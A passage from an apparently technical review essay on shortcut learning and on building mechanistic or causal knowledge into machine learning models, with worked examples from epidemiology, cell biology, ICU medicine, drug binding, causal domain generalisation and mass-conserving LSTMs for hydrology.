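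*Crossley, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable mechanistic operator recovery with biologically-informed neural networks**, distinguish this structural problem from a practical one, in which the equations would allow a unique answer but the available data are too sparse or uninformative to provide it. The early phase of an epidemic is a case of the practical problem. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infectious people I follows

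dI/dt = βI − γI,

where β is the number of people each infectious person infects per day and γ is the rate of recovery. The solution is I(t) = I(0) exp((β − γ)t), so case counts reveal only the difference β − γ. The basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible, is the ratio β/γ. The table compares two epidemics with the same early growth.

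| | First epidemic | Second epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| β, infections per day | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| γ, recovery rate per day | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Basic reproduction number | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cut in transmission needed to stop growth | 75% | 60% |
| Growth rate after a 65% cut | +0.04 | −0.025 |

Both epidemics double every 2.3 days, and no test on early case counts could tell them apart. But if a government cuts transmission by 65%, the first epidemic keeps growing and the second shrinks. A model with the correct equation and the wrong pair of parameters would fail under this distribution shift, much as a model that relies on a shortcut does. A study of individual patients would distinguish the two epidemics, because people stay infectious for an average of 1/γ days, which is ten days in the first and five in the second. Later case counts would also help, because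 the epidemics slow down at different points as people become immune.

Using a network to set β and γ from other inputs doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the network can still output any pair with the right difference.

### Learning unknown terms: cells closing a gap

Biologists often know which processes are involved without knowing their exact formulas. *Hybrid Forest Models* (Käber and Pichler, 2026) notes that ecologists usually treat process models and machine learning as competitors. A hybrid can combine them by keeping the known structure of a process model's equations and learning the uncertain parts, as a universal differential equation does.

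Lagergren, Nardini and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically-informed neural networks guide mechanistic modeling from sparse experimental data*, applied this idea to scratch assays. In these experiments, biologists grow a layer of cells, scrape a gap in it and record how the cells fill the gap. The cell density u follows

u_t = (D(u)u_x)_x + G(u)u,

where D(u) is how readily cells move at a given density and G(u) is how fast they multiply. One network represented the density, and two more supplied D and G. To the usual loss of a PINN, Lagergren and colleagues added penalties for biologically implausible values, and for a D that falls or a G that rises as the cells become more crowded. The data came from prostate cancer cells at six starting densities, with measurements at only 37 positions and five times for each.

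After training, Lagergren and colleagues solved the equation with the learned D and G. When the starting density was high, the predicted cells moved and multiplied too quickly during the first day. Because D and G depended only on density, the networks could not make cells at the same density behave differently early and late. This restriction revealed that the model was missing a process, which an unrestricted network might have fitted without anyone noticing.

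Lagergren and colleagues then multiplied the right-hand side of the equation by a learned function T(t), which rises towards 1 over time, so that the process starts slowly and speeds up towards its full rate. This removed nearly all the systematic error. Finally, they replaced the three networks with simple formulas that matched their shapes. For the highest starting density, this new model had an error of 387, compared with 964 for the standard equation, in which D is constant, and 928 for a version in which movement increases with density. They also compared the models on a score that penalises extra parameters. The new model did better at five of the six densities and slightly worse at the other.

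The delay may be real, since scratching can damage cells at the edge of the gap. But T(t) can fit anything unusual about the first day, whatever its cause. The parameters also differed across the six experiments, though one would expect them to be similar if the model had captured the whole mechanism. The growth rate rose from 0.053 per hour at the lowest starting density to 0.095 at the highest, and the baseline rate of movement rose about sevenfold. Lagergren and colleagues suggest that the data cannot separate movement, growth and delay, or that further processes are missing. They measured the model's fit on the same experiments they used to build it, and left testing on held-out times for later work.

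Crossley and colleagues studied this kind of network on simulated data generated from known equations. They found that small changes to the network's design or training could substantially change the learned mechanism while leaving the fit almost unchanged. In their simplest test, the true D was constant and the data covered densities between about 0.4 and 0.6. The network learned D well within this range but not outside it. Its predictions for the original experiment remained accurate, but predictions for an experiment at other densities could have been badly wrong.

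It is useful to check a learned equation by solving it from the starting state, as Lagergren and colleagues did, instead of relying on the network fitted to the data. In a test with movement, drift and growth all unknown, the fitted network matched the true density throughout, but the solution of the learned equation did not match it where there were no cells, because the learned drift and growth were wrong near zero density. *Computationally efficient mechanism discovery for cell invasion with uncertainty quantification* puts confidence intervals around the learned functions, which can show where the data provide little information about them.

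### Expert equations for drug response

In medicine, researchers often know equations for quantities that hospitals don't measure. In *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs*, Qian, Zame and colleagues (2021) modelled COVID-19 patients who might receive dexamethasone, a drug that dampens the immune response. Pharmacologists had already written equations for five variables: viral load, two kinds of immune response, and the drug's concentration in the blood and lungs. But intensive care units record other things, such as vital signs and blood tests.

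Qian and colleagues connected the two sets of variables as follows, where z is the five expert variables, m is a set of additional hidden variables, a is the treatment and x is the patient's measurable condition:

dz/dt = f(z, a)
dm/dt = N₁(m, z, a)
x = N₂(z, m, a).

The function f contains the pharmacological equations, with some coefficients learned, and N₁ and N₂ are neural networks. The recorded measurements equal x plus random error. Another network estimates the patient's initial state from the measurements so far. The design has the same three layers as the *Xylella* model, except that networks supply part of the process and most of the observation model. The additional variables m cannot affect the expert variables z, so z always obeys the pharmacological equations.

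Qian and colleagues trained their hybrid model on up to 1,000 patients from a Dutch database and tested it on 1,000 others. The model predicted 27 measurements over the next 24 hours. The table gives the typical errors of the hybrid, the best of seven other models, and a model with the expert equations and a learned output but no additional hidden variables.

| Training patients | Hybrid | Best other model | Expert equations with learned output |
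|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.633 | 0.662 | 0.718 |
| 250 | 0.605 | 0.649 | 0.704 |
| 500 | 0.529 | 0.600 | 0.702 |
| 1,000 | 0.511 | 0.599 | 0.713 |

The hybrid had the lowest error at every dataset size. The difference at 100 patients is uncertain, since the standard deviations there exceed 0.5. Surprisingly, the hybrid's lead grew with more data, from 0.029 to 0.088. If the equations mainly made up for a shortage of data, the lead should have shrunk. Perhaps the networks need a fair number of patients to connect the expert variables to the measurements, but the experiment doesn't show this.

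The equations also allow shortcuts. Both networks receive the treatment as an input, and doctors choose treatment partly by how ill a patient is. The networks could therefore learn to interpret a dose of dexamethasone as a sign of severe illness, in addition to or instead of learning the drug's effect. Their predictions would then be accurate for patients treated in the usual way but would mislead a doctor who wants to know what a different treatment would do. The test could not reveal this problem because the test patients came from the same database.

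### When a good prediction gets the effect backwards

*Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in models of blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes often take insulin, which lowers glucose, at about the same time they eat carbohydrates, which raise it. A model trained on their records can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

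A simulated example from the study shows why. The true equation is

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂,

where x₁ raises y, as carbohydrates raise glucose, and x₂ lowers it, as insulin does. In the data, x₂ is almost exactly 1.5 times x₁, so the two inputs together contribute about x₁ − 1.5x₁ = −0.5x₁. But −2x₁ + x₂ also comes to −0.5x₁. A model with these coefficients fits almost as well as the true one, although both effects have the wrong sign. If someone then raises x₁ by one unit and leaves x₂ alone, the true input to the equation rises by 1 and the model's falls by 2.

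Zou and colleagues used real data from 143 exercise sessions by 78 people to predict glucose during the half hour after exercise. They started from an established simulator of insulin and glucose and built three hybrids, each more flexible than the last. The first let the simulator's parameters change over time, the second also added a learned correction, and the third kept only the simulator's map of which variables affect which. The hybrids generally predicted glucose better than either the simulator or purely learned models.

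The researchers then had each model predict which of three possible interventions, such as eating 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate, would lead to the highest average glucose. Most of the hybrids and purely learned models did no better, within statistical error, than random guessing, which is wrong 67% of the time. The hybrids did worse the more flexible they were. Even the correct map of causes was not enough, because it does not show whether an effect is positive or negative.

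Zou and colleagues solved much of this problem by adding more knowledge to the training objective:

L = (1 − α) · prediction error + α · ordering error.

The ordering error is large when a model gives a low probability to the intervention that experts know would raise glucose most. Experts can supply this ordering without knowing the size of each effect. As α increased from zero, the hybrids made far fewer ordering mistakes, and over a wide range of α their predictions of glucose stayed about as accurate as before.

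This is some of the clearest evidence that built-in knowledge can correct a misleading correlation, and that the knowledge has to concern that correlation. But the main test used the same kinds of intervention as the training penalty, so good results are partly expected. In a harder test, the researchers trained models on the orderings for carbohydrates and insulin separately, then tested them on different doses of insulin taken with the same meal. Most models still improved for moderate values of α. When up to 20% of the training orderings were wrong, the benefit shrank but did not disappear. In all of these tests, the right answers came from medical knowledge and not from giving the interventions to patients.

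### Checking a heart alarm against blood pressure

Biological knowledge can also enter a model through a second task. Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but many of these alarms are false. A loose electrode or a patient's movement can produce an electrical signal that looks like the real rhythm. Unlike these faults, a real change of rhythm affects blood pressure. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) used this difference to train a network on 5,037 alarms from three American hospitals.

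The network classifies each alarm and also sets six parameters of a simple model of the arteries, including the heart rate. The central equation is

C dP/dt = Q − P/R,

where P is pressure, Q is blood flow from the heart, C is how easily the arteries stretch, and R is the resistance of the smaller vessels. Between beats Q is zero, so the pressure falls exponentially, like the drug concentration in the earlier example. During training, the network incurs a penalty when the simulated pressure differs from the measured pressure. The aim is to encourage its internal representation to reflect the circulation as well as the electrical signal.

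The method scored 85.08 out of 100 on a measure that heavily penalizes missing real alarms, compared with 80.08 for the best earlier method. Comparisons by Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues suggest that the physics contributed little to this improvement, although they call it the main reason. Their basic network scored 80.84, and adding artificial noise and other disturbances to the training signals raised this to 81.71. Reconstructing signals with an ordinary network, without any physics, gave 84.16. The equation therefore accounts for the last 0.92 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.65 between training runs.

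The model with the equation did somewhat better when labels were scarce. With 5% of the labels, it scored 64.74, compared with 62.17 and 62.72 for two versions that had a second task but not the same physics, though these gaps are also within the variation between runs.

The equation was a weak check on the network because the error in the reconstructed blood pressure fell by only 2–3% during training, and only 36% of the recordings included blood pressure. The equation also applies only to the simulated pressure, so the network can produce a plausible pulse and still classify an alarm based on an electrical fault. All three hospitals contributed to both the training and the test data, so the results don't show whether the method would reduce shortcuts at a new hospital.

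### Protein–ligand binding

Drug discovery is a harder case. Many drugs are ligands, small molecules that bind to a protein, and developers want to predict where and how strongly a ligand will bind. The strength, called affinity, depends on both molecules, but models can often predict it from the ligand alone because features such as the ligand's size are linked to affinity in the training data. Such a model can do well on familiar kinds of ligand without having learned anything about the protein, so it is of little use for choosing a drug for a new target.

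PIGNet, a physics-informed network for predicting affinity, addresses this by building in terms for the physical interactions between protein and ligand. In a simple version of the idea, the total energy is

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼ,

where i runs over the ligand's atoms, j over the protein's atoms, and eᵢⱼ is the energy of each pair. Without a protein there are no pairs and the energy is zero, so the model can't use the ligand entirely on its own. But a ligand's size can still affect the sum. If each ligand atom has five close neighbours in the protein and each pair contributes −0.1, a ligand with 20 atoms has an energy of −10 and one with 40 atoms has −20, whatever the protein. Larger ligands do often bind more strongly, so this is partly real physics. A model could nevertheless rely on it too much, especially if a network sets each eᵢⱼ from features that identify the ligand.

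Predicting the structure of the bound molecules raises a similar problem. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a ligand. According to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, AlphaFold3 placed 80.5% of ligands to within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) on a standard benchmark, and 93.2% when researchers specified the pocket. A model could achieve many of these results by recalling similar complexes from its training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depended strongly on how similar a complex was to the training data, on every measure of success it used.

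*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested these models by altering binding sites. If the parts of a protein that hold a ligand disappear, the ligand should no longer bind in the same way. A model that has only learned where the ligand usually sits would still put it there. The changes were chemically and biologically plausible, and the paper found notable conflicts between the predictions and basic physical principles. The models had learned a good deal about known complexes without reliably learning what holds them together. The same kind of test would be valuable for models with physics built in, because an interaction term can be in the equation and still have little influence on the prediction.

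## The case for building in only causal structure

In the drug example, causal knowledge blocked a shortcut that the equation allowed. Some researchers therefore argue that modellers can leave out the equations and build in only a causal prior, an assumption about which variables cause which. In their view, a model will keep working in a new hospital, country or year if it uses only relations that stay the same there, and causal relations are the most likely to do so.

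A causal prior also takes less knowledge than an equation. Nobody can write an equation for how pneumonia produces the pixels of an X-ray, but any radiologist knows that a hospital's metal token has nothing to do with the disease. Climate scientists have used similar reasoning to choose their models' inputs, and AI developers have tried it on the models that score chatbots' answers during training.

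### Stable relations and accurate ones

Suppose an input X1 causes an outcome Y, which causes a second input X2:

Y = X1 + noise with variance s
X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

For example, X1 could be the amount of a virus that a patient inhaled, Y the severity of the illness and X2 the patient's fever. The value of s differs between hospitals because some have more varied patients.

The two inputs give two estimates of Y, one with an error variance of s and the other with an error variance of 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are

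1/(1 + s) for X1 and s/(1 + s) for X2.

A regression on both inputs therefore learns weights of 0.5 and 0.5 where s = 1, but 0.2 and 0.8 where s = 4. A regression on X1 alone learns a weight of 1 in every hospital.

However, a stable rule is not always accurate. With weights w and 1 − w, the variance of the prediction error is w²s + (1 − w)²v, where v is the variance of the noise in X2. The table gives this variance for three rules. The last column covers the case where something disturbs X2, such as a hospital giving some patients a drug that lowers fever.

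| Rule | s = 1, v = 1 | s = 4, v = 1 | s = 1, v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Both inputs, weights learned at s = 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both inputs, weights learned at s = 4 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 5.8 |

When only s changes, both unstable rules outperform the stable, causal rule, even in the hospital where they were not learned. The causal rule performs better only when X2 becomes much less reliable.

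Nastl and Hardt set out the general result in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*. If the inputs include every direct cause of Y, and the settings differ only in changes to the inputs, the causal rule has the smallest worst-case error, however large those changes are. When the changes are mild, a rule that uses inputs other than the direct causes can do much better.

### Searching for stable inputs

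*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses stability to discover causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction, takes data from several settings and tests every possible set of inputs. It keeps a set if the distribution of Y, given those inputs, appears to be the same in every setting, then reports the inputs common to all the sets it keeps. It keeps the set of true causes with high probability, so any input it reports is very likely a cause. This holds only if the settings do not alter the process that produces Y and if no unmeasured variable affects both Y and the inputs.

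The test covers the noise as well as the weights, so it would reject even X1 in the example above, where s changes. Suppose instead that the noise in Y always has a variance of 1. Between two settings, the variance of X1 rises from 1 to 3 and that of the noise in X2 rises from 1 to 4.

| Inputs | First setting: weights, error variance | Second setting: weights, error variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
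| None | –, 2 | –, 4 | Reject |
| X1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Keep |
| X2 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.5, 2 | Reject |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2, 0.8 | Reject |

Only the set containing X1 survives, so the method correctly reports X1 as a cause. But if the variance of X1 had stayed the same, the distribution of Y would not have changed either, and the empty set would also have survived. The surviving sets would then have had no variable in common, and the method would have reported no causes.

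This caution limits the method in practice. When Nastl and Hardt applied it to six real datasets, it reported causes in only one. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) also points out that the data at hand can rarely confirm such results, so it is hard to know when to trust them.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of inputs is impractical for an image, where no single pixel is a cause anyway. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns stable features instead of selecting inputs. It divides a model into a part φ that turns the input into features and a part f that makes a prediction from them. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, summarise the objective as

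minimise the sum of R_e(f∘φ) over all settings e, where f must be the best predictor from φ in every setting,

and R_e is the average error in setting e. In practice, developers usually replace the requirement on f with a penalty.

In the first example, suppose φ produces a single number and f multiplies it by a constant. If φ is X1, the best multiplier is 1 for every value of s, so X1 meets the requirement. If φ is 0.5X1 + 0.5X2 and X1 has a variance of 4, the best multiplier is 1 at s = 1 but 1.14 at s = 4, so this combination fails the requirement.

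Unfortunately, X1 is not the only feature that passes. Consider X2 − 0.5X1, again with a variance of 4 for X1. The best multiplier is the covariance of this feature with Y divided by the feature's own variance:

(0.5 × 4 + s) / (0.25 × 4 + s + 1) = (2 + s)/(2 + s) = 1.

This feature therefore passes at every value of s, although it relies on X2. Its error variance is always 2, while that of X1 is 1 in one training setting and 4 in the other, or 2.5 on average, so IRM would choose the wrong feature. If the noise in X2 rose to 9, the chosen feature's error variance would rise to 10.

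Adding a hospital where X1 has a different variance would rule this feature out, but adding hospitals with other values of s would not. The training settings have to differ in ways that rule out the shortcuts, and a model with many possible shortcuts may need many settings. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2021 that, even in a simple linear model, IRM can need more training settings than there are spurious features. They also showed that with nonlinear features, IRM can fail badly on data that differ substantially from the training data, even though it was designed to handle such data.

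Experiments with IRM have also been discouraging. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and many other methods on image datasets and found that none systematically beat ordinary training on the pooled data. On tabular data, Reddy and colleagues report that IRM averaged 64.9% accuracy in new settings, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary neural network and 77.0% for boosted decision trees. They averaged over random training configurations instead of tuning each method, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

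### Using a causal diagram

When experts know the likely shortcut, they can draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and use it to work out what a prediction must not depend on. Veitch and colleagues showed in 2021 that the right independence condition varies with the diagram.

In the X-ray case, both the disease and the hospital affect the image, and the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. A model that uses only the effects of the disease should give patients with the same diagnosis similar scores at every hospital. Its average score should still be higher at hospitals where the disease is more common, as a perfect detector's would be.

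The drug example needs another condition because kidney function affects both a patient's ward and the drug concentration. The prediction should not depend on the ward among patients with the same kidney function. Requiring the same average prediction in every ward would be a mistake, because the true concentrations at the first hospital differ between wards.

Makar and colleagues used this reasoning to train image classifiers when the training data include a label for the shortcut. Their method first reweights the examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. It then penalises differences between the network's features for images with and without the shortcut. The reweighting matters because once the shortcut and the answer are unrelated, good features should have the same distribution in both groups.

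Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested similar combinations. In one task, a network had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with fluid or a woman without it. In another task, a network had to find deposits called drusen in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. They then reversed the link in the test data, so that 95% of the images had the pairings that were rare in training.

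Most of the methods divide the network's features into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalise dependence between the two. Two of the penalties use distance correlation and mutual information, which are standard measures of dependence. Rebalancing instead shows the network the rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often. The table uses the same ranking score as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, but in percent, so random guessing scores 50.

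| Method | X-rays, original test data | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 79 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information penalty | 88 | 85 | 97 |

Knowing the shortcut clearly helped. On the reversed X-rays, ordinary training did slightly worse than guessing, while the best methods scored only a few points lower than on the original test data. But rebalancing alone achieved nearly all of this gain. The best methods beat it by one point, well below the three to five points of variation between training runs. The penalties added more on the eye scans, although the results for rebalancing varied widely there.

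The causal diagram may explain why the distance correlation penalty did so little for X-rays on its own. Before rebalancing, fluid and sex are strongly linked, so features that accurately predict one must be statistically related to features that accurately predict the other. The penalty therefore conflicts with accuracy, and rebalancing removes this conflict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual information penalty worked well without rebalancing.

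A third penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, scored only 49 on the reversed X-rays. This is weak evidence against Makar and colleagues' method, which uses the same measure differently. Müller and Berens's formula compares the distribution of the disease features with that of the shortcut features, so the penalty would be zero if the two sets of features were identical, even though they would then be completely dependent.

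Müller and Berens also found that the methods helped less when the link in the training data was weaker. In a third task, on handwritten digits, the methods brought no substantial gain until the link held in more than 85% of cases. All the tests involved one known shortcut with a label for every training image. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a model can switch to another shortcut when developers block the first.

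### Penalising reliance on irrelevant features

Experts can also mark the parts of an input that should or should not matter. In 2017 Ross and colleagues proposed penalising a model when its output is sensitive to a part that an expert has marked as irrelevant. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, write the training objective for methods of this kind as

L = label error + λ‖attr(x) − e(x)‖,

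where e(x) marks the relevant features, attr(x) estimates how much each feature affects the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the first example, the output's sensitivity to X2 is simply the weight b on X2. With a penalty of λb², training minimises

(1 − b)²s + b² + λb²,

which is smallest at b = s/(1 + s + λ). At s = 1, a penalty with λ = 8 reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.1. The weight never reaches zero, because this is a soft constraint. Here it would be easier to delete X2, but a shortcut in an image is rarely a separate input that a developer can delete.

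According to Tao and Shokri, these penalties often fail in large networks because the estimates in attr(x) can be poor guides to what the network uses, and because the two terms of the objective can pull the weights in opposite directions. Discouraging one wrong reason also does not ensure that the network learns the right one. Their method alternates between fitting the labels and making the network's features resemble those it computes from the relevant region alone.

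In one test, Tao and Shokri trained networks to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then tested the networks on the triangles and circles alone. After training on 100 drawings, half of each animal, networks trained only on labels averaged 62.3%, compared with 60.6% for Ross and colleagues' penalty and 81.3% for the alternating method. With 1,000 drawings in a ratio of one to nine, the alternating method had no advantage, and all three methods scored between 82.4% and 83.4%. The drawings were very simple, and Tao and Shokri were comparing their own method with a rival.

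Marking a region doesn't help when the shortcut covers the whole image. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) notes that attribution methods can miss a model's reliance on colour or scale. It proposes counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes small realistic changes to an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then judges whether the true answer has changed too. If a change of tint makes the classifier call healthy tissue cancerous, the teacher rejects the new answer, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. The method creates counterexamples that the training data lack, and nobody has to name the shortcut in advance.

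Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with four others under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and the rarest combinations of class and shortcut had eight training images each. The table gives the percent accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, for four of the nine datasets. In the tissue slides, the shortcut is a tint that differs between two hospitals, and in the follicle images it is the follicle's size.

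| Correction | Synthetic squares | Tissue slides, two rare groups | Tissue slides, one rare group | Ovarian follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 52.1 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Give more weight to groups with large errors | 61.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Penalise sensitivity to the shortcut | 79.6 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

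The penalty in the fourth row can target a tint because it acts on the network's internal features instead of on pixels. The method compares the features of images with and without the shortcut, finds the direction in which they differ, and penalises the output's sensitivity to changes in that direction.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. But its teacher was a second network that had already learned the task without the shortcut by training on balanced data, while the other methods received only labels for the shortcut. Delzer and Bender helped develop the method, so an independent comparison with human teachers would be more convincing.

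The study also shows that labels for the shortcut are hard to get. An automated tool used to find the groups produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In one of those five, just 20% of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there.

### Do causal inputs predict better in new settings?

Nastl and Hardt tested the central claim on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from different settings, such as different racial groups in the diabetes task. They used published research to sort the inputs. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They classed obesity and diet as arguably causal, because a diagnosis can also change how people live.

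The researchers then trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models with every available input had the highest accuracy in both familiar and new settings, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell less between settings than that of models with only causal inputs. Five tasks had inputs that were effects of the outcome, and adding these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new settings in all five. In the eight tasks where the researchers could run IRM and four other causal methods, none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs.

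This result is partly due to how few inputs counted as causal. In predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 inputs did. In seven tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the more common answer every time. The arguably causal inputs are a fairer test. In 15 of the 16 tasks, models that used them lost about as much accuracy between settings as models that used every input, so dropping the remaining inputs brought no clear gain in stability.

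Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that the study did not meet the conditions under which causal inputs should perform better. They examined three tasks in which the causal models had done especially badly. Many inputs labelled causal, such as place of birth in predicting income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between settings, while for many non-causal inputs that relation barely changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both the inputs and the outcome.

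They also simulated data in which causal inputs do win, using

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all inputs did better. When s became −1, reversing the relation, the model with x alone did better. The turning point follows from the equation if x and r are unrelated. The extra error from using r is proportional to (1 − s)², and the extra error from ignoring it is proportional to s². The causal model therefore wins only if s falls below 0.5, which means that r must lose more than half of its influence.

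This reply explains the results well, and Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory. In their simulations, causal inputs did better only after a strong shift. But the reply does not help modellers much, because if careful experts mislabel the inputs of ordinary datasets, other modellers probably will too. They also cannot fix the labels by calling an input non-causal whenever its relation to the outcome changes, because then the claim that causal inputs are stable could never be wrong.

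Reddy and colleagues trace the problem to unmeasured causes. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps. Income can then be a real cause of receiving them and still relate to the outcome differently in each state. Inputs that are not causes can help by carrying information about the missing variable. Boosted trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new settings with causal inputs, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all inputs. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal inputs than with all of them, at 73.8% against 73.3%, so the remaining inputs made little difference to either model.

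The ward can play the same role in the drug example. If a hospital does not record kidney function, the ward is a useful substitute for it. A model that uses the ward will then predict better at every hospital that admits patients the same way. The model will still fail at the second hospital, which admits patients differently. A causal diagram can show that the ward is only a substitute, but not whether the next hospital will admit patients the same way.

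## The case for leaving the structure out

Since experts often get the structure wrong, some researchers argue that modellers should build in as little of it as possible and train flexible models on large, varied datasets instead. A wrong equation or a mislabelled cause stays in place no matter how much data the model is trained on, whereas a flexible model can keep improving.

Varied data can also remove shortcuts. In the drug example, records from a hundred hospitals with different admission rules would include many intensive care patients with healthy kidneys, so the ward would no longer reliably predict the concentration.

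### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods based on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

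Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and eventually a general method based on search or learning does better. He therefore advises researchers to build in only methods that can discover simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, not the ideas themselves.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about performance, and its examples provide little evidence about shortcuts. The rules of chess and Go never change, and a program can generate as many games as it needs, whereas a hospital only has data from the patients it treats. Sutton also notes that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, so even his own examples retain some built-in structure.

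### What hydrologists' equations leave out

Predicting a river's flow from the weather is a better test, because hydrologists have both established equations and decades of records from hundreds of basins. *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?* (Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) argues that these records contain significantly more information than hydrologists have turned into theory.

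Advocates of leaving the structure out rely mainly on a 2019 experiment on 531 American basins. An LSTM predicted daily flow in basins outside its training data. On average, it did better than both the National Water Model and a conceptual model that, like HBV, represents a basin as a set of connected water stores. Modellers had fitted the conceptual model separately to each basin's records, so it had information that the LSTM lacked.

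This is stronger evidence than a good score on basins used in training, although all the basins were in the contiguous United States and the same shortcut could have worked in all of them.

Nearing and colleagues also reject a common explanation that traditional models transfer poorly to new basins because they have too many parameters and too few constraints. LSTMs have far more parameters yet transfer better, and they improve when trained on many basins together, while traditional models get worse. Nearing and colleagues conclude that the theory is at fault and that the structure in traditional models "actively hurts us".

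The experiment suggests that the usual equations describe whole basins poorly, but it doesn't show that all structure hurts. Feng and colleagues' hybrid nearly matched an LSTM after they modified the equations and let a network set the parameters. The editorial *Hydrology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that machine learning often predicts streamflow better, but attributes this to the fragmentation of hydrology into narrow specialities. On this view, better theory could still close the gap.

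### How a mass-conserving LSTM routes water

One way to find out whether structure hurts is to add a single law to an LSTM and leave the rest of the model much the same. An LSTM stores its memory in a list of numbers c, called cell states. Each day it updates them and computes an output h:

c[t] = f[t] c[t−1] + i[t] g[t]
h[t] = o[t] tanh(c[t]).

Here g is new information from the day's weather. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory the network keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it outputs. The network computes all four from the day's inputs and its previous output. The cell states have no physical units, and nothing forces the predicted flow to balance the rainfall.

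In 2021 Hoedt and colleagues introduced a mass-conserving version, the MC-LSTM, in which each cell holds an amount of water in millimetres. If x is the day's rain, the update is

m[t] = R[t] c[t−1] + i[t] x[t]
c[t] = (1 − o[t]) m[t]
h[t] = o[t] m[t].

The entries of i add up to 1, so they divide the rain among the cells. R is a table of fractions that moves stored water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so this step neither creates nor destroys water. The gate o then releases a fraction of each cell's water, and the rest stays. The network can still set all these fractions from temperature, sunlight and the basin's attributes.

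Some rain never reaches the river because it evaporates or sinks into deep aquifers. The MC-LSTM therefore has a discard cell, whose output does not count as streamflow. The table shows one day with 10 mm of rain and no movement between cells.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Discard cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored water, mm | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Share of the rain | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Water after the rain, mm | 25 | 43 | 2 | 70 |
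| Fraction released | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | – |
| Water released, mm | 5 | 4.3 | 1 | 10.3 |
| Water kept, mm | 20 | 38.7 | 1 | 59.7 |

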